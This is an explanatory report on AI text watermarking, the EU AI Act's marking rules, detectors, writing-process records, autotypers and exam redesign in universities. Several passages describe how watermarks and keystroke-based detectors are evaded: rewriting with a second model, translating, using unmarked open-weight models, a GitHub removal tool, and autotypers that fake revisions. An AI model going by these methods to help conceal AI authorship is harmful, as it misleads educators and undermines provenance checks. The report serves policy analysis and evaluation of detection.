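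The tests in the earlier section on humanizers measured whether humanized text got past AI detectors, which don't have the watermark key, so they don't settle whether humanizers remove watermarks. A tool could fool those detectors with plainer words and longer sentences while keeping many short phrases intact. No published test seems to have run watermarked text from Claude or ChatGPT through the commercial humanizers and checked the results with the developer's own detector.

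Companies that sell humanizers can't easily check whether their tools remove OpenAI's watermark either. They can test each new version on Pangram for the price of a subscription, but OpenAI gives its watermark detector only to approved researchers and expert organizations. A seller's refund for text that fails an AI detector therefore doesn't cover text in which OpenAI finds its own watermark. Independent researchers could test whether humanizers remove these watermarks, even without Google's or OpenAI's key, because Google has published a reference implementation of SynthID-Text and OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source.

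## What can marking rules achieve when some writers want no mark?

Text carries a watermark only if the company running the model adds one. OpenAI had a working watermark for years and chose not to use it. European law now requires AI companies to mark the text their systems generate, but students can still easily get unmarked text in several ways.

### The watermark OpenAI held back

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's text watermark and the detector for it had been ready for about a year. According to The Verge's summary of the story, *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, the company was divided over releasing them. Releasing them seemed responsible, but some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text.

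OpenAI gave different reasons in public. Its post *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), updated that month, explained that the company had put audio and video ahead of text because people widely consider them riskier. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) lists other objections that OpenAI raised in 2024. Users could remove the mark. Even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong flags at ChatGPT's scale, since 1% of a million human-written essays is 10,000. Marking would also place a greater burden on people writing in a second language, who rely more on AI for help.

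All of these objections still apply, but the commercial worry depended on OpenAI acting alone. If only one company marks its text, customers who dislike the mark can move to a competitor. In August 2026, the business press reported that users were cancelling their Claude subscriptions over Anthropic's watermark. Google had been marking Gemini's text since 2024 with far less public attention. A law that binds every competitor removes most of the disadvantage of going first.

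### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply systems generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms both dates.

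Article 50(2) places the marking duty on the supplier of the AI system, so a student who removes a mark from an essay does not break it. The Act's other rule on text, Article 50(4), covers publications that inform the public on matters of public interest, so it does not cover coursework.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, sets out how companies can show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission warns that companies that do not sign will have to prove to national authorities that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, most of which do not develop AI models. The Commission's updated list has 95 signatories to the Code's section for suppliers of AI systems and 192 to its section for organisations that publish AI content.

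Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as suppliers. The list does not include DeepSeek or Alibaba, the Chinese companies behind some of the most popular open-weight models, or Elon Musk's xAI. It also has no entry for the humanizers Undetectable AI, WriteHuman or HIX Bypass, though the companies behind them could have signed under other names.

The Code's requirements for text depend on whether the text is in a file. A Word document, a PDF or a web page can hold signed metadata, so suppliers must add both that and a watermark. Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, has nowhere to store metadata, so a watermark is enough. Suppliers may leave very short text unmarked, but they must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The drafters accepted that the mark may be unreliable in such text, so they let suppliers restrict the detector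 to verified experts.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) narrow the duty to mark AI output. The exemptions listed by the law firm Stephenson Harwood include source code, AI translations, short outputs such as captions, and standard editing that does not change the meaning. A chatbot that completes a programming assignment therefore does not have to mark the code. The translation exemption leaves a gap because translating a marked essay destroys its mark, and the translation tool does not have to add a new one.

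### Can a lecturer test an essay today?

| Company | Text it marks | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's output worldwide | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; other companies' products if they opt in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | Gemini's consumer products | No public tool for text |

Anthropic first promised to mark output from models launched from 2 August. By early December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 models, including several that predate the law. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how readily the model picks less likely words. Rijo reported in October that OpenAI's marking would reach ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU within weeks.

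Gaumann and Veale thought most AI essay tools simply passed students' requests to a large developer's model, so whether an essay is marked may depend on that developer's rules. An app that uses Claude this way now returns marked text whatever its owner wants. OpenAI lets the app's developer decide, as Southern (2026) describes in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. An essay mill has no reason to opt in, although an app sold in the EU has its own duty to mark text.

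A lecturer who suspects an essay was written by AI usually cannot test it herself. Her university could apply to Anthropic, whose preview is open to educational organisations. OpenAI and Google also signed the Code, under which verified educational and research organisations with a legitimate need should get free access to the detectors. But the university would have to deal with each company separately, and negative results from all three would not rule out the use of another company's model.

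On 2 December, when the grace period for the EU's watermarking rule ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that AI companies were still struggling to give people a way to check whether text was AI-written. Scott Aaronson, who proposed a watermark while working at OpenAI, was pleased that the law had passed but disappointed that the public had no effective detector.

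The Code gives universities better terms than some had with Turnitin. A company that signs the Code must delete a submitted text as soon as the test is done, whereas Arcadia and Southampton dropped Turnitin because it wanted to use students' work to develop its products. Signatories must also offer a digitally signed copy of the result with a timestamp and a code computed from the text, so a misconduct panel could confirm which version of an essay the university tested.

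By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can agree on a standard way of sending a text to the right detector, run a shared detector, or put a publicly readable "signpost" in the text that shows which company to ask. A signpost would save the lecturer from having to search for the right detector, but a student could also read it before submitting the essay and learn that the text was marked.

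Without such a system, more marking can make checking harder. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines 100 companies that all run the same open model, each with its own key. Someone checking an essay would have to try 100 detectors. If each had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, an essay that a student wrote alone would have a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 human texts. In the earlier green-list example, that would raise the number of green tokens needed for a flag from 117 out of 200 to about 127.

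### What a found or missing mark proves

Finding a mark in an essay is good evidence that a particular company's model processed the text, but it does not show that the model wrote it. Anthropic warns that people use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise, and that someone may have changed the text or combined it with other writing afterwards. *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, an article in Monash University's magazine Monash Lens, argues that nobody should treat a watermark as conclusive evidence of wrongdoing.

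A missing mark is almost no evidence that a person wrote the text. The text may come from an unmarked model, be too short, or have lost its mark through rewriting. As an invented example, suppose students used AI to write 300 of 1,000 essays, but only 60 of those still carry a mark the university can test for. The detector finds 54 of the 60 and wrongly flags 7 of the 700 human-written essays.

| Result | Essays | Written by AI | Share written by AI |
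|---|---|---|---|
| Mark found | 61 | 54 | 89% |
| No mark found | 939 | 246 | 26% |

A clean result lowers the chance that a randomly chosen essay was AI-written only from 30% to 26%, so a student could not use one to prove her innocence. The 89% chance that a flagged essay was AI-written is too high because the example leaves out honest students who had a chatbot polish their work.

### The dispute over proofreading

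Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objected that Claude's watermark flags text the model has only proofread, even though the Act exempts such text, while a publisher can release an article written entirely by AI without a label. The publisher's exemption, in Article 50(4), covers only the visible label, and applies if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The hidden mark that Article 50(2) requires should still be present if the text came straight from the model.

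Anthropic accepts that proofread text can carry its watermark. The model adds the watermark to everything it generates, whatever the user asked for. The Code encourages marking at the model level because companies that build products on a marked model then get the mark automatically. The exemption for editing allows companies to leave edited text unmarked but does not require them to.

How often this affects honest students depends on how much of the essay Claude changes, because the words it copies carry almost none of the mark. Suppose the essay has 2,000 tokens and the mark is as strong as in the green-list example, where 70% of the model's words are green instead of 50%.

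| Share of tokens Claude chose | Green tokens expected | z |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,020 | 0.9 |
| 13% | 1,052 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 1,120 | 5.4 |

At a 1% false positive rate, the detector would flag the first essay rarely, the second about half the time and the third nearly always. Correcting spelling and punctuation is therefore probably safe. But if a student asks Claude to make her English sound more natural, it could easily choose 30% of the words, and the mark would then be strong even though every idea was hers. The law firm ArentFox Schiff similarly warns in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that a detector could flag a passage that a person mostly wrote.

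OpenAI's 2024 worry about second-language writers is therefore partly justified, though for a different reason than with AI detectors. Students who are less confident in English are more likely to ask for heavy polishing, which would leave a watermark in their text. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a limited vocabulary should not itself raise a student's score, because a watermark detector looks for a key.

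### Avoiding the mark without any skill

A student can produce unmarked text without understanding watermarks, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with software that does not add a mark. Under the Code, companies that release such models under open-source licences need only advise users not to remove metadata, while other suppliers must forbid its removal in their terms.

OpenAI's October plan covers ChatGPT users in the EU, but the essay mills' main markets were English-speaking countries outside the EU. ChatGPT is also the chatbot students are most likely to use. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* describes a consumer survey from spring 2026 in which 68% of people aged 20 to 24 used ChatGPT, while Claude, whose text is marked everywhere, reached only about 10% of consumers of all ages.

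Other countries' laws do little to fill this gap. According to the think tank CEPA, the US has no federal marking rule, and California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. China goes further than the EU by requiring visible labels as well as hidden ones, but a student can easily delete a visible label from an essay.

Rewriting an essay with a second model removes most of the first model's mark. A humanizer that uses a language model also generates text, so its seller should have to mark the output if it offers the tool in the EU. The seller has a strong reason to contest this, because a mark would defeat the tool's purpose. It might argue that the tool only edits, since it is supposed to keep the meaning, and that standard editing is exempt. A regulator could reply that rewriting nearly every sentence is not standard editing.

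The Code forbids signatories to offer or promote tools designed to get around the marks, but it does not bind anyone else. A free program advertised as removing Claude's watermark appeared on the software-sharing site GitHub within a day of Anthropic's announcement, according to MIDiA Research. Nemecek and colleagues note that it received more than 10,000 stars, GitHub's form of endorsement, within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

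Signed metadata is even easier to lose, because copying and pasting the text leaves it behind. Anthropic offers the public a free checker for files that carry its metadata, but it helps with essays only if a student hands in the file exactly as Claude produced it.

### Claims that only the company can check

Nemecek and colleagues think the main problem with current marks is that outsiders cannot check the companies' claims about them. Anthropic says its watermark does not affect quality, contains no information about the user and survives light editing. Critics say it makes the writing worse, helps the company track people and is easy to remove. The critics have no access to the system, and Anthropic has not released the evidence they would need to test its claims.

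To see which complaints were plausible, the researchers tested Google's published version of SynthID-Text on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 questions with and without the watermark, using the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. It then answered again without the watermark from a different seed, to show how much two ordinary answers differ. The watermark changed the perplexity of the prose by 0.3% on average, while a different seed changed it by up to 1.5%. A language model that compared the answers in pairs had almost no preference.

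They also gave the models 364 programming problems. The watermark had no measurable effect on Gemma's programs, but it reduced the share of Llama's that passed their tests from 63.8% to 60.7%. The detector did little better than guessing on code, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57. The complaint about quality seems unfounded for prose. Detecting a mark in programming coursework would be weak evidence even if a company added one.

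These results apply to the published method on two small models. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same comparison on Claude, because users cannot turn its watermark off. Outsiders can fully test only one of the Anthropic assurances that the researchers examined, the one about hidden characters and extra tokens, and inspection so far supports it.

The claim about tracking is the hardest to settle. The published method puts no information about the user into the text, but a company that gave each customer a different key could identify the customer by finding out which key matched. Outsiders could not distinguish this from a single shared key. Only an independent auditor with access to the company's keys could, and no organisation yet has that role.

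The researchers ask companies to publish matched samples with and without the mark, disclose their settings and provide detectors that give a score instead of a verdict. They also want accredited audits, a common test protocol and a common way of querying detectors. The Code covers only some of these requests. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can rely on internal tests, which the authorities may review, so a university may never see an error rate for student essays.

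A student who says a mark is wrong can challenge the result only through the company that holds the key, sets the threshold and runs the test. Nemecek and colleagues were writing in September, before OpenAI announced its plan. Since then, universities in Anthropic's preview have been able to fill one of the gaps themselves, by asking Claude to polish essays that students wrote before 2022 and counting how many of them Anthropic's detector flags.

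### Who benefits from marking?

Supporters can point to uses where nobody is trying to hide AI text. A company can check its own documents, and a platform can look for large quantities of unedited AI text. A university could also measure AI use without accusing anyone. If it tested 10,000 anonymised essays at a 1% false positive rate and found marks in 800, at most 100 of those would be expected by chance, so at least about 700 would have passed through a model that marks its output. The real number of AI-assisted essays would be higher, but students' natural style would not distort this minimum the way it can distort an AI detector's results.

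Marking could also make cheating less convenient. MIDiA Research argues that even easy workarounds take effort. A student who used to paste in a free chatbot's answer may now feel she has to rewrite it or pay for a humanizer, which might introduce factual errors. Analysts at the research firm Gartner, quoted by Information Age, expect transparency rules to make it harder for people to pass off AI content as their own. They also expect some workers to switch to AI tools their employers have not approved. Students could similarly switch to a model that doesn't mark its text.

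A mark's deterrent effect depends on somebody testing for it. If no lecturer can read the mark, a buyer's chance of being caught doesn't change. Some students would probably still believe it had risen and be deterred, since the students in Rigby and colleagues' experiment seemed to overestimate small risks.

Opponents argue that marking mostly affects the wrong people. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) compares the mark to a badge of shame in its title. The research centre CREATe argues that text watermarks both catch too much and miss too much. If a student openly uses Claude to improve her English, her text keeps the mark, while a student who buys a humanizer probably removes it. The Notre Dame tests found the same pattern with AI detectors, which flagged light edits far more often than humanized text.

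That is a strong argument against punishing students because of a mark, but a weaker one against marking itself. The mark doesn't harm the first student if her course allows editing and her university understands what the result means. Universities still have reason to be cautious, because people already tend to read a detector's percentage as a verdict, and "Claude's watermark found" sounds more certain than a percentage.

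The two sides also disagree about who should have the detector. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026), a site about constitutional law, criticises the Code for making detectors public by default for images, audio and video, where determined bad actors have the most to gain. It favours the kind of staggered access that the Code allows for free-form text. The same reasoning applies to essays, because humanizer companies could use a public detector too. But if access is restricted, a student who has used Claude only to correct her English cannot check whether her essay carries the mark before she submits it.

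## Can a record of the writing process prove that a person wrote the text?

Watermark detectors and AI detectors both examine the finished essay. Many lecturers now ask instead for evidence of the writing process, which a student can supply without any company's watermark key. A record of an essay growing over two weeks is good evidence that a person or program typed it during that time, but much weaker evidence that the student thought of the words, because she could have copied them from another screen.

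### What the records contain

| Record | What it captures | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and drafts | The text at a few moments the student chooses | The student, then the university |
| Version history | Edits and their times | The company that hosts the document |
| Replay and tracking tools | Edits, time spent, pasted passages | The toolmaker or the teacher, depending on the tool |
| Keystroke log | The time of each key press | Whoever runs the writing platform |

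Essay mills began selling study notes and early drafts along with essays before chatbots became a serious rival. In 2023 the Kenyan newspaper The Standard reported that universities sometimes asked students for these records, and that essay firms supplied them for an extra fee.

Version history is harder to buy ready-made because the word processor creates it as the student types. In ASCD's *Grading writing just got weird*, a teacher describes a syllabus that requires students to give the teaching team edit access to the Google Doc for every major project and advises them to write all their drafts in it. Browser extensions make the history easier to read. Draftback plays the edits back like a film and does not collect user data, according to Alice Keeler's *Google Docs Draftback to See Typing History* (2022). The extension described in Chrome Web Store's *Revision History* also counts edits,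 totals the time spent writing and lists pasted passages. Tiku's *These teachers fight AI cheating* (2026) reports that the director of the University of Baltimore's writing program recommended Brisk, a free app that tracks students' activity as they write.

These tools can expose last-minute pasting, but they can also mislead. The ASCD teacher concedes that the history is less helpful when a student has a burst of ideas and scraps everything at 1 a.m. The teacher then relies on knowing how the student writes, but a lecturer with 200 students usually doesn't know that. A student who drafts on paper, or dictates to another program and pastes in the result, would also leave a suspicious history.

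### Software that types

Autotypers type slowly, make typos, and fake deletions and revisions to fool teachers who check the version history. The adverts that the New York Times found in June 2026 often promoted the apps as a way to gain free time. Duey.ai told customers that while they were out with friends, their document would look as if they had written it, The Star reports. A video for another app, Typeflo, suggested that students watch YouTube and eat a sandwich. Typeflo's registered owner, a medical professor at Emory University, said his teenage son had developed and marketed it. The app disappeared after the newspaper got in touch.

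It is easier to measure how widely autotypers are advertised than how widely they are used. HotAir's *AI cheating is becoming impossible to detect* (2026) reports that one clip about the autotyper and humanizer Grubby AI had almost half a million views, but some viewers may have been teachers, or people who were only curious or amused. The autotyper in Chrome Web Store's *Docs Dripper* had six users, though its developer openly advertised that it got around version-history checks. The recommendations in Chrome Web Store's *Google Docs AutoTyper* list several autotypers alongside Revision History and GPTZero's extension, which replays students' writing for teachers. Grammarly also sells to both teachers and students. Its "authorship" tool analyses a document's history for professors, while the same app can generate and humanize text for students.

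None of this shows how often autotypers fool teachers. A convincing replay may matter less than it seems, because few lecturers have time to watch one for every essay, and a summary of edits and hours spent would be easier to fake than a whole writing session.

### Composing and copying at the keyboard

Keystroke logs contain much more detail than version history, and researchers have tested using them to distinguish composing from copying. Kundu, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs*, trained classifiers to separate students' own writing from AI-assisted writing using pause lengths, typing rhythm and editing behaviour. They proposed the method as a supplement to plagiarism checks. Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, reused their data to examine what happens when a student types out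 a chatbot's essay by hand.

The main measure was how uneven the typing was, calculated as

δ = standard deviation of the gaps between key presses / average gap

In 13,000 sessions by 1,060 people, δ averaged 0.99. Simulated scripts that typed fast and evenly averaged 0.15, and a threshold of 0.27 separated the two groups without error. But when 34 people typed out AI-written essays, their δ also averaged 0.99 and all 34 passed as human. The classifier correctly detected that a person was typing, but this doesn't show who wrote the essay.

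A stricter threshold could help only if people type differently when they copy. The table gives the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. The last column assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

| What people typed | Difference between composing and copying | Lowest possible error rate (guessing gives 50%) | Copied sessions caught at a 1% false positive rate |
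|---|---|---|---|
| Set phrases | 1.28 | 26% | about 15% |
| Whole essays | 0.14 | 47% | about 1% |

The second row is closer to coursework, but it comes from only 34 copied and 37 composed sessions, so the true difference could be somewhat larger. Condrey also gives a proof that timing contains no information about where the words came from. The proof assumes that a person types a given text with the same rhythm whether she is composing or copying, which is nearly the conclusion itself, so the real evidence is the measurements.

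Later work suggests that better measures exist. People slow down when they compose harder content, but hardly do when they copy it. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) reports a correlation between a passage's complexity and the gaps between key presses of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. A classifier using seven timing features reached an AUROC of 0.83 on essays by 4,971 writers. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it would catch about 16% of copied essays at a 1% false positive rate. Condrey works for Writerslogic, a company that builds keystroke analysis systems, so the negative results in the first paper are more credible than the positive ones in the second.

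A student who mixes her own sentences with a chatbot's is even harder to identify. In 1,446 sessions in which people wrote with suggestions from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, those who accepted at least half of the suggestions typed slightly more unevenly than the others, which made them look more human by this measure.

Condrey also generated 2,000 typing sessions that imitated human rhythm in three ways. Five classifiers labeled at least 99.8% of them as human, but those classifiers had not been trained on imitations. The total variation distance between imitated and human δ better indicates what a retrained detector could do. It was 0.81 and 0.89 for the two cruder imitations, so a detector might catch most of them. It was 0.28 for the best imitation, so a detector that used only δ could catch at most about 29% at a 1% false positive rate. Commercial autotypers could be better or worse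 than these laboratory imitations.

Keystroke timing can help identify who typed a text, which matters for contract cheating. People have recognisable typing rhythms, so a log could show that a ghostwriter had worked in a student's account, as some Kenyan writers do. This would require a sample of the student's own typing for comparison, and it would give the university or its supplier biometric data on honest students too.

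### Can revisions show thinking?

Goldbach, whose company sells technology for recording the writing process, argues that drafts reveal learning because they show arguments failing and being rebuilt. Condrey similarly argues for examining the content of revisions. People who are composing delete half a clause, rephrase it and go back to change an earlier sentence, while people who are copying mostly move forward and correct typos. Software could therefore compare the number of changes to the meaning with the number of typing corrections.

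Using a record of the writing process to prove authorship is plausible, but no one has established its error rate yet. Condrey notes that researchers still need a collection of real writing sessions and sessions with faked revisions. Goldbach claims that a paraphrasing tool cannot fake a history of thought. A tool that only returns finished text can't, but autotypers already fabricate revisions, and essay mills were selling drafts years ago. An honest student who plans everything in her head or on paper might also revise very little on screen.

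A writing record is more useful to a student defending herself than to a university trying to prove misconduct. If an AI detector flags her essay, she may be able to show three weeks of messy revisions and explain why she dropped her second argument. She could have faked all of it, but that would have taken much more work than most cheats want to do. A missing record proves very little, unless the university told students in advance to keep one and made allowances for those whose way of writing doesn't leave one.

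### Watching, asking and staging the work

Supervised writing avoids the question of where a text came from, because the university controls what students can consult. It stops humanizers and autotypers, and it stops ghostwriters if somebody checks identities. The University of Bristol's *Exam-type assessments* describes closed-book exams as secure against AI but recommends balancing them with other tasks. Bristol calls this a "Swiss cheese" approach, in which each kind of assessment has holes that the others cover.

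Imperial College London's *Option 2* asks departments planning supervised writing to decide whether students will write by hand or on computers, who will provide the computers, how to monitor them and what to do for students with additional needs. It warns that in some cases the only option is a space with no internet access. Software that locks down the browser can block an autotyper, but Condrey points out that it cannot stop a student from copying an essay from a phone under the desk.

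An oral defence tests whether the student understands what she submitted. Newcastle University's *AI in assessment* suggests short defences, "explain your method" interviews and quick walk-throughs of program code. It also suggests marking students' progress and decisions as well as the final product. A student who bought her essay could prepare by studying it, though she would then have learned some of the material.

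The examiner time needed depends on how many students a department questions. If an interview takes 15 minutes, a class of 200 needs 50 hours from one examiner. Times Higher Education's *Sampled vivas are pivotal in combating AI cheating* argues for oral exams for a sample of students. Questioning a random 20 of the 200 would take five hours. If the examiner recognised half of the cheats questioned, each cheat in the class would have a 5% chance of being caught. In Rigby and colleagues' experiment, a 1% risk largely ended demand when the penalty was harsh. A student who cheated on eight essays would have about a one in three chance of being caught at least once.

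Oral exams produce false positives too. Suppose two of those 20 students had cheated and the examiner caught one, while 5% of the 18 honest students froze and could not explain their own work. On average, nearly half of the students who failed would be innocent. Both rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for short defences of coursework. Until someone does, a bad interview justifies a second conversation or a supervised rewrite, but not a punishment.

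Staged coursework makes cheating less convenient but doesn't prevent it. The University of Bristol's *Designing assessment to maximise student learning in the context of AI* recommends building up a task over the term, with feedback and some in-person work. It also suggests journals and handwritten accounts of how the student reached the result, with alternatives for students who need them. Chatbots can write a reflective journal, so the in-person sessions probably provide most of the evidence of authorship.

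### What England's regulator concluded

Between June and September 2026, the Office for Students and Advance HE held roundtables and interviews and ran an online survey, mostly about English institutions. *Making AI work for students* (Office for Students, 2026) concludes that AI detection tools do not reliably identify AI use, and that universities usually cannot establish whether a student followed their AI policy. Students were often unsure what the policy allowed. The regulator says secure assessments, designed to keep AI out, will often be the most effective. It also supports tasks that use AI in realistic ways, if they still measure what the student knows.

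Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) describes the accompanying guidance as a push for universities to consider returning to in-person and closed-book exams. The think tank Policy Exchange had gone further in August, saying that unsupervised online exams already failed regulatory requirements, according to MLex's *UK universities need stronger exam regulation to keep pace with AI* (2026).

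The research also explains why honest students might welcome some checks. Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026), who work for the two organisations, write in *Making AI work for students* that some students felt pressure to use AI because it seemed the most reliable route to a good grade. Many were frustrated that their universities apparently could not tell human work from AI work. *Making AI work for students* also cites HEPI research suggesting that 94% of students use generative AI for assessed work. When use is that common, evidence that a student used AI is almost no help in deciding whether she cheated.

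McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, finds the conclusions fairly obvious and wants more on how to put them into practice. She points out that universities are redesigning their teaching with no roadmap and little money. The regulator's method could not measure the effect of these changes because it collected people's views rather than comparing courses before and after.

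Evidence on whether redesign reduces cheating is thin. Sweeney counted fewer suspicious essays after he redesigned his course, but the count depended on markers' suspicions. *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Brown University professor made the opposite change, switching to take-home exams after a mass shooting, and discovered mass cheating. This suggests that supervision had been preventing some cheating, though it is one professor's experience in unusual circumstances. Comparable figures on staff workload and on differences between groups of students are also missing, so universities are choosing exams largely because they are obviously harder to cheat in.

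### Who pays for the certainty?

Critics of process records object that universities would be watching students write. This objection is strongest for keystroke logs, which capture hesitations and identify the typist. Condrey's later system stores only timing, rounded to 5 milliseconds, to limit how much it reveals about the person. Version history is less intrusive, and a student can keep it private unless she needs it. But sharing it soon stops being voluntary if lecturers become suspicious of students who decline.

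Exams and interviews raise different problems for disabled students and those working in a second language. The regulator's research found that AI may particularly help these groups to learn, and an exam that bans AI removes that help when they are being assessed. Universities can reply that students may use AI during term but still have to show what they know, with extra time or a computer if they need it. These adjustments also have to be secure, or the students who receive them will face more suspicion than others.

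Speaking tests can also reward confidence. Goldbach objects that they penalise people who think slowly and write well. Tes says they might favour affluent pupils, since poorer children are more likely to start school behind in language. It adds that England removed speaking from the final grade in GCSE English partly because the marking was unreliable. These are strong arguments against awarding marks for fluency. They apply less to an interview that only checks whether the student knows her own essay, although nerves would still affect the result.

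A university could save staff time by letting a language model conduct the interview. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) describes a prototype that reads a submission, asks the student questions about it and uses the answers to assess whether the work is likely to be the student's own. A human examiner receives the transcript and makes the decision. However, students interviewed alone at home could pass the questions to a chatbot, so the university would still need a supervised room.

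Exams cannot replace long-form writing, because they test what a student can write in two or three hours, without the weeks of reading and rebuilding that Goldbach values. Newcastle tolerates coursework that is vulnerable to cheating but important for learning, as long as students demonstrate the key skills securely elsewhere in the same stage of the degree. A history department could keep its long essay, give it less weight and rely on a supervised exam for proof of competence. Some students would still buy the essay, but they would gain fewer marks by doing so.
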